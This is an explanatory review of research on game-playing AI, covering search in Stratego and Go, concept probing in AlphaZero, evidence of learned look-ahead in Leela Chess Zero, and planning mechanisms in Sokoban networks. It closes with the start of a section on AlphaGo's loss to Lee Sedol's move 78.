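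Their own program, Ataraxos, uses search as well as self-play. Like AlphaStar, it limits how far training can change its policy, but it doesn't rely on human games. Training starts with large updates and a strong penalty on extreme policies, then reduces both. Keeping the update size matched to the penalty prevents learning from cycling, and the smaller penalty at the end lets the policy become more precise.

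Ataraxos also has a belief network. Self-play records show where every piece was, so the network can learn to predict hidden pieces from what a player could see. It samples likely arrangements, so it doesn't need to list all 10³³ of them.

To choose a move, Ataraxos draws samples from the belief network. In each sample, it plays out every candidate move for a while, using its policy network for both sides, and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. It then adjusts its policy for the current decision as if these results had come from one more step of self-play training, and picks a move from the adjusted policy. After a search, it can bluff somewhat more or less often without switching to always or never bluffing.

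In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated player of all time. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer received extra money for each win or draw, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net had no such opportunity. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

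Training cost only a few thousand dollars. The result shows that search can work even with a huge amount of hidden information. But the match doesn't show how much of Ataraxos's advantage over DeepNash came from search, because the two systems were also trained differently.

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach in a smaller version of Stratego, where it beat three of the four top-ranked players. They also used it in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu, where it outperformed the best earlier programs. They say it is practical for problems that have a fast, accurate simulator.

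*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows that search isn't always necessary. It describes a transformer trained to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players move armies across a partly hidden map. The agent learned through ordinary self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public server. Generals.io has far fewer kinds of units and actions than StarCraft II, so AlphaStar may still have needed its league and human games.

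## What can be read from the search tree and the networks?

A program that searches keeps a record of each decision. AlphaGo's search tree stores each move's prior, visit count and average value, with separate totals for the value network and the rollouts. Anyone with the tree can see which continuations the program examined and how each one scored. It is much harder to find out why the networks produced those scores.

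### A position from a game against Fan Hui

Silver and colleagues published a record of one decision AlphaGo made as Black in an informal game against Fan Hui, showing six kinds of information separately.

| Information | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Value network's estimate after each legal move | How good the move looks with no further search |
| Average of the value network's estimates below each move | How good it looks after the search has followed it further |
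| Average of the rollout results below each move | Whether fast games to the end give a similar answer |
| Policy network's probabilities | Which moves a strong amateur would be likely to play |
| Share of simulations each move received | Where the search spent its effort |
| Main line, the path with the most visits | How the search expects both sides to continue |

Comparing the rows is more informative than reading any one of them. Suppose the value network gives Black a 45% chance of winning right after a move, but the average over the positions searched below that move is 60%. The improvement must come from later positions, which a reader can find by following the visit counts down the tree. Google's account of move 37 does not include this comparison.

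Fan Hui did not play the reply in AlphaGo's main line, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it to his own. The main line contains the moves the search favours for each side, so it is closer to advice for Fan Hui than to a forecast of his move. His later agreement suggests the advice was good, although one position chosen as an illustration can't show how often professionals would agree.

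A score in the search tree can be traced to positions further down, but the positions at the bottom have only a number from the value network or a rollout. If the network rates a position at +0.3, the tree doesn't show whether the reason is a weak group in one corner or a lead in territory. KataGo's ownership predictions can show which areas of the board the network expects each player to hold, but not why.

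The tree also has little information about moves the search neglected. If a move has a very low prior and no visits, the prior is the only recorded reason for rejecting it. MuZero's tree contains hidden states, so a reader would have to replay the moves under the real rules to see any boards.

### How AlphaGo Zero's play changed during training

Researchers can also learn about a network by watching how its play changes during training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero's play at three points in a three-day training run. After three hours, the program focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and life-and-death (whether a group can avoid capture). By 70 hours, its games were balanced and involved several fights at once.

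The timeline also covers joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners. AlphaGo Zero found several of these without seeing a human game, but it did not keep playing all of them. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played an invasion also common among professionals, and it later switched to a previously unknown variation.

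AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which are forced chases across the board, much later than DeepMind expected, although they are one of the first things people learn about Go. One likely reason is that a person can learn a ladder as a rule. Every step repeats the same pattern, so the player only has to look along the diagonal for a stone that would break it. AlphaGo Zero's network had to discover that a stone on the far side of the board could decide a fight, using filters that each cover only a 3-by-3 area. Its search couldn't easily make up for this, because a long ladder takes dozens of moves to play out. The original AlphaGo avoided the problem because its input included information about ladders.

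This evidence is fairly weak. The dates for the professional corner sequences show when each sequence first appeared in self-play, and a program can play a sequence before it can tell when the sequence is useful. The descriptions of the program's style are DeepMind's own interpretation of a few games.

### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple concept gives 1 if the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took more complex concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from the evaluation rules in Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 others themselves.

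For each concept they trained probes, which are small models that try to predict the concept's value from the network's internal activity. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers called activations. If z is the list of activations for a position, the probe predicts

w · z + b,

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant b. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this total to a probability. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the squared error on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to zero and so limits overfitting.

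McGrath and colleagues then tested each probe on new positions and scored it by

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

If always guessing the average gives an error of 4 and the probe's error is 1, r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board input and on random numbers in place of a concept. They repeated the procedure at every layer and at many points during a one-million-step training run.

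Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's activations. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer predicted it with an r² above 0.75. Probes began to detect many other concepts at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run produced a very similar pattern. Probes for threats and material imbalance were most accurate in the early layers and less accurate in later ones, so the network may compute this information as an intermediate step. Probes predicted several concepts about pawns poorly at every layer.

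In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out pending captures, so its evaluation can ignore them, but AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. The probe was therefore predicting Stockfish's score from activations that reflect a somewhat different evaluation.

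### The order in which AlphaZero learned

In a separate test, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. Material (the pieces each side has left) began to help the prediction at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to help from 32,000. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weight for each type of piece approached its conventional value by 128,000 steps.

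Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, reached similar conclusions by looking at games. He studied 100 games for each pair of successive versions before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better. In his view, the version at 64,000 steps was better at evaluating king safety, and the one at 128,000 was better at evaluating which attacks would succeed.

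Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers started games from ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences fit his suspicion but are too small to be strong evidence for it.

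AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, where H bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2^H moves. The untrained network spread its probability evenly over all 20 legal first moves. After a million training steps, its choice was equivalent to between seven and eight moves, depending on the run. In recorded human games from before 1800, nearly all players began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, so the equivalent was only 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 3.7 among top players.

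This is partly because AlphaZero started with random weights, while human players copied one another, and only 135 recorded games survive from before 1800. The final levels also aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero learned from games with deliberate randomness in the moves.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences varied by chance between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a traditional pawn move. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good. Human players took much longer than AlphaZero to appreciate the Berlin defence, which became fashionable after Kramnik adopted it.

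### Why a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses a concept

Every concept in the study is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information needed to compute it. A layer can rearrange this information but can't add to it. A rise in r² measures how much better a simple weighted sum can recover the concept after the rearrangement.

A probe can read a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer had only two activations, x and y, and later layers used only x. If y were 1 when the player had both bishops and 0 otherwise, a probe could read the concept perfectly from y, but changing y would not affect the move or the value.

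A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the correlation may hold there too. The test of AlphaZero's value output has the same limitation, since a concept can predict the value even if the network doesn't use that concept to calculate it.

A low score is equally hard to interpret, because the network may store the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, or spread it over more activations than the penalty allows. For example, a layer might mark an attack on a queen at whichever square the queen occupies. A probe with few nonzero weights would then detect the attack only on the squares where queens most often stand.

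A more direct test is to change the network's activity and see whether its output changes. McGrath and colleagues point out that such a change can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, where its output may mean little. Changing the position is also difficult. For example, a player may be unable to move a queen because it shields the king from attack, and removing the threat to the queen would put the king in check.

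### Finding concepts that human games lack

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not already know.

They first collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not. In each position they ran a search and compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had explored and rated lower. They then looked for a vector v, a list with one weight per activation, such that

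v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. For lines that AlphaZero might have chosen to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Suppose a layer had two activations, with values of 0.6 and 0.3 on the chosen line and 0.2 and 0.5 on the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) then scores the chosen line 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2. Of the vectors that fit, the method prefers the one with the smallest total weight, so that it captures as little irrelevant information as possible. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to require some margin between the scores.)

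Many of these vectors describe familiar ideas or apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by testing whether another network could learn from each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on the concept's positions helped the student much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

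The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. From each set they derived basic patterns of activation and tried to rebuild each concept's vector by combining them. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% and left less than 2% of the original candidates.

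The filter for "novel" concepts shows only that a concept fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. The activations for both sets of positions come from AlphaZero's network, because nobody can record what the human players were thinking. A grandmaster might know such a concept well but seldom reach a position that calls for it.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether vectors of this kind affect play, using themes from a set of chess puzzles. When they added a small amount of a theme's vector to the activations, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the vectors that had fitted new positions best. This is evidence that the network uses such directions, and a probe alone can't provide that evidence. However, the test covered only themes that people had already named.

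### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the next test: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

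| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth did so by only one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred. But puzzles on the same concept are related, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied.

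The study also had no comparison group. Student networks had learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the natural move when the answer comes from AlphaZero. That would raise their scores on new puzzles even if they had learned no particular concept.

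One grandmaster's results show what learning a concept might look like. In a first-round puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues note that provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea, but that the plan that follows may be new.

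Matching AlphaZero's move is an imperfect test of understanding. In another puzzle, a grandmaster chose the right pawn move before any teaching but missed the queen move that completed the plan, and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept. Conversely, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to help another person or program solve a task. By that definition, better results on new puzzles are the right kind of evidence. A stricter test would require players to explain in advance when the idea applies and when it doesn't, or to use it in their own games. That would be difficult because the method produces a vector and a set of examples, but no description of the idea in words. The grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common.

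### Correct moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without looking for any particular concept. Each of the network's 15 layers modifies a running set of activations. They passed the activations from a given layer directly to the network's output stage, which gave a policy for that layer. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models.

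The moves chosen this way improved unevenly from the early layers to the later ones. In a tournament among the policies, the one from the twelfth layer was rated 1,117 Elo and the complete network 2,268. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, the middle layers checks, and only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice.

In other puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer, but the network finally chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 similar ones that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network valued the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move it chose. A search one move deep, using those values, would therefore have preferred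 the correct move to the one the policy chose.

The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They measured how strongly each layer's preferences matched concepts such as king safety, and found that later layers matched the safer concepts more strongly. When they altered the activations to counteract this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

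Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations and the moves changed too, which is better evidence than a probe could give that the network uses something related to safety. The 71.7% covers only positions where caution was a mistake, so it doesn't mean that the altered network would play better overall. They also report that the network's internal look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles, so a failure to calculate the winning line does not explain the wrong moves.

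## Does a game-playing network look ahead inside itself?

Leela's policy network finds some moves that seem to need calculation, although it picks a move in a single pass without a search tree. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The network might choose the knight move because it has represented the rook move that follows, or because it has learned that a sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the pieces around the king form a certain pattern.

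A network could choose the same move by looking ahead or by recognising a pattern, so researchers can't tell which it did from its playing strength. If it looks ahead, a probe should be able to find later moves in its activations. Since a probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, researchers then change the activations that seem to represent a later move and check whether the network's choice changes as expected. Some networks can also run for longer on the same position. Extra time should help a network that is still calculating, but not one that has already recognised a pattern.

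Looking ahead along one line of play is also simpler than search, which compares several lines, and a network could look ahead without searching.

### The squares of future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a team led by Erik Jenner at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The transformer keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Its final score for a move depends only on the lists for the move's starting and ending squares. The team guessed that the network also stores information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

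The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning line. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the rook move in the example is the third move. To find difficult puzzles, they used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 weights. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's winning moves more than 10% probability, or if the large one gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Look-ahead is most likely in these positions, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

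The main test was activation patching, which replaces part of the network's activity on one position with its activity on another. For each puzzle, the team made an altered position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that ruined the winning move according to Leela but barely changed the small network's preferences, which excluded obvious changes such as a new pawn that guards g6. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the winning move became less likely, the original activations must have held information that the network needed.

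The team measured the change in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Leaving out that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, 61 squares remain. Patching even the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

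The important information was on the altered square in the early layers, on the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and on the first move's landing square in the late layers.

### A link from the third move to the first

Leela is a transformer that passes information between squares through 360 attention heads. Each head gives a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and the weight sets how much information one square receives from the other. In the patching tests, the head labelled L12H12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was on the link from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

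Jenner's team set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

The team also found heads that follow the way pieces move, with 22 connecting squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move brought a rook to a new square, for example, the team blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from that square, except back to where the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival, but it had lost a route for working out what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this kind of block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had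 little effect.

The team also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. For each square y, the probe computes a score

(U h(y)) · (V h(t)),

where h stands for a square's activations, t is the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

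In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The share in the original collection was 47%. When the two squares differed, the effects were generally much smaller, and the single link in head L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. This head may therefore be partly specialized for sacrifices.

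The opponent's reply had no comparable effect in the patching tests, which is also odd, since a player who calculates has to consider it. The team suggests that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same Leela network on longer lines. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a "123" puzzle, all three land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles and mattered less in the others, and no single head stood out in 123 puzzles.

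Changing the activations on the fifth move's landing square often made the right first move less likely. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles but barely visible in 11233 puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, the third, fourth and fifth moves repeat the pattern of a sacrifice, in which the player moves to a square, the opponent lands on it, and the player moves somewhere else. Attention head L12H12 responded to this pattern both at the start of a line and two moves later, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different depths. A few types of puzzle did not fit this rule.

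The network's look-ahead seems to be close to its limit at seven moves, counting the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. A probe predicted the square where the seventh move lands only slightly better than a probe on a random network did, and patching the network's activations at that square had a small effect.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met the conditions, including a probability of at least 30% for each of two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, whichever line was patched. The network therefore has information about both lines at once, and the later moves of each affect its choice.

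This is not yet evidence that the network compares the two lines by value, because probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of B's first move will tend to raise the probability of A's. The effects were also small, and Cruz measured them in groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether the network is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

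### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Jenner's team used only puzzles that Leela solved, so they couldn't see what happens when the network looks ahead and still plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated their tests on the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't.

The forgotten puzzles showed the same pattern as the solved ones. The third move's landing square was unusually important in the middle layers. Removing the single link in attention head L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

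The middle layers may find these moves simply because the early and middle layers favour aggressive play. About 77% of the correct moves are checks and 78% are captures, so a layer that favours checks will sometimes be right without any calculation. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Removing the single link moved it out of first place in 29.9% of them. In those puzzles, look-ahead was evidently keeping the move first. In the rest, the network may have used other links, or the move may have ranked first for simpler reasons.

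In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first after the last attention step, and dropped it only in the final stage of the last layer. Leela isn't trained to drop these moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces its training targets, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. The likelier cause is the preference for safe play that they had found in the last layers.

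They also tested the correction for this preference on 10,000 general puzzles. With the correction at its best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's choice, so someone who could read the future moves inside the network still couldn't be sure which move it would play.

### A Sokoban network with no planning built in

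Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small maze until every box is on a target. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban and other puzzles with ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave it no search, no model of the game and no structure designed for planning. The network has three layers that combine convolutional filters with a memory laid out as a grid matching the board. It runs all the layers three times before each action.

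Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In their view, a program that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time. After a billion training steps, their network solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large residual network. A program designed to imagine future play solved 84%. After only 20 million steps, their network solved 80%, while no other program they tested solved more than 25%. Their network also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first action.

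One would expect these results from a network that plans. But good heuristics could also generalise to new levels, and a network that applies its rules repeatedly might improve its answer with extra time.

### Reading and editing the plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this kind. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when choosing actions.

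The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

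The routes also changed in ways that suggest evaluation. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. New sections grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. These are hand-picked examples, so the evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence that the network forms plans.

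To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. Adding a probe's weights for an answer to a square's activations makes the probe more likely to give that answer for the square. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the correct direction to the square at the start of the long route, until the player reached that square or pushed the box off it. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

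| Layer edited | Player walks the long way | Player pushes a box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded between 4% and 34% of the time. The drawn routes also changed to match the edits.

These were simple levels the researchers designed themselves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

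They also edited the activations more precisely. To raise the probe's score for "up" from 12 to 30, for example, they made the smallest change that would add 18 and set the scores for the other directions to zero. Edits to a box's direction changed the network's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the success rate was 82.5%. Once they stopped imposing a worse plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

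Edits to the player's own path succeeded much less often, in at most 20.7% of cases, although similar edits had worked well for Bush and colleagues. This is probably because the player could choose where to walk in Bush's test levels, whereas on difficult levels the box plan mostly determines where the player has to go.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square, and the researchers found that 59 of them record planned paths. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

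If a box stands on the first square of a row and its target is on the fifth, the player has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first reads the board and activates the "right" channel on square 1 and on square 4, next to the target. One set of filters then extends the path forwards from square 1 to square 2. Another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3, and the two halves meet. Other filters let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

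If the row contains a wall, the network puts a negative number in the "right" channel at that point. The same filters that extend a path then carry that number back towards the box, erasing the path. A route in another direction can then replace it, which is a simple form of backtracking.

Channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. A separate group of channels stores plans for later, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square and then another box down across the same square.

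To check that these channels matter, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kinds of filter in four other networks they had trained separately.

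The mechanism also implies that if paths fade as they grow longer, stronger extension filters should help on large boards. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied these filters by 1.4.

### What extra thinking time does

A thinking step gives the network the same board again and ignores the network's chosen action. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that six thinking steps at the start raise the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrinks slightly beyond 16 steps. The 2025 paper reports the same 4.7% gain from showing the network the first board ten times.

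Bush and colleagues made their network wait for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, and the plans they decoded with probes became steadily better predictions of what it later did. Among versions saved early in training, those whose plans were easiest to decode also gained the most from waiting.

Extra thinking time helps partly by preventing hasty mistakes. In the levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it would have pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which could block the way for the other boxes.

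The network also gains computing time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these detours, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The decoded plans were worse than usual when a detour began and improved about 60% faster during it than at other times. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early detours. When the researchers replaced a detour with an equal number of thinking steps, the network then followed the same path it had taken after the detour for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

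The researchers also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these networks did so instead of walking in circles. Most detours seem to give the network time to finish its plan, though some may be accidents.

### Could a collection of heuristics explain the results?

A heuristic is a rule that usually gives a good answer without calculation, and a large enough collection of heuristics can look like planning. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which networks that seemed to follow an algorithm for arithmetic turned out to be using many such rules.

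Pattern recognition could account for much of the chess evidence. Suppose Leela has learned to recognise positions in which a rook can give mate on h4 once a pawn has left the h-file. A detector for this pattern might mark h4 as important and send a signal to g6 that supports the knight sacrifice. That would explain the importance of h4, the link in L12H12 and the success of the probe. It would also explain why the results depend so much on sacrifices and checkmates, which often follow familiar patterns.

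Separate pattern detectors explain less well why L12H12 plays a similar role at the third and fifth moves, or why blocking information about what a piece could do from its future square does harm. Separate detectors would not need to share these parts. Even a detector of this kind would use information about a later move to choose the present one, which is look-ahead in a modest sense. The studies don't show that Leela works through the position after each move, as a tree search does.

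In Sokoban, the heuristics explanation is harder to defend, because researchers can watch the plan form and trace it to particular weights. Fixed reactions to the board don't explain why the plan improves while the board stays the same, or why editing the stored plan sends a box along a different route. The mechanism builds a new path for each level by combining simple local rules, much as ordinary path-finding programs work by repeating simple rules.

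Heuristics explain some of the network's limits. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15 by 15 but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, regardless of thinking time. The benefit of thinking time also did not match the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed for the same levels.

It is also unclear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each possible plan and did not find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare plans by their predicted results. The mechanism they described in 2025 does let plans compete while they are still partial paths, though this is much cruder than AlphaZero's search. A path's strength doesn't depend on its length. A short route usually wins because its two halves meet first,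 and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

Sokoban also suits this mechanism unusually well, because boxes move one square at a time and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a residual network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. The chess evidence is narrower still, because all three studies ran their main tests on the same Leela network, using puzzles chosen to be difficult and to have clear winning lines. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks. None of these studies tested a network that plays Go.

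## Why do superhuman programs still lose to unusual play?

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol came in the fourth game of their match, on 13 March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake.

### Move 78

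Lee's move was a wedge, a stone placed between the opponent's stones, near the centre of the board. Google put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gave for AlphaGo's move 37. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go forum thread, Uberdude points out that a prior this low would have kept the move out of most of AlphaGo's simulations before Lee played it. As with move 37, a search might need to visit the position 10,000 times or more before trying the move once.

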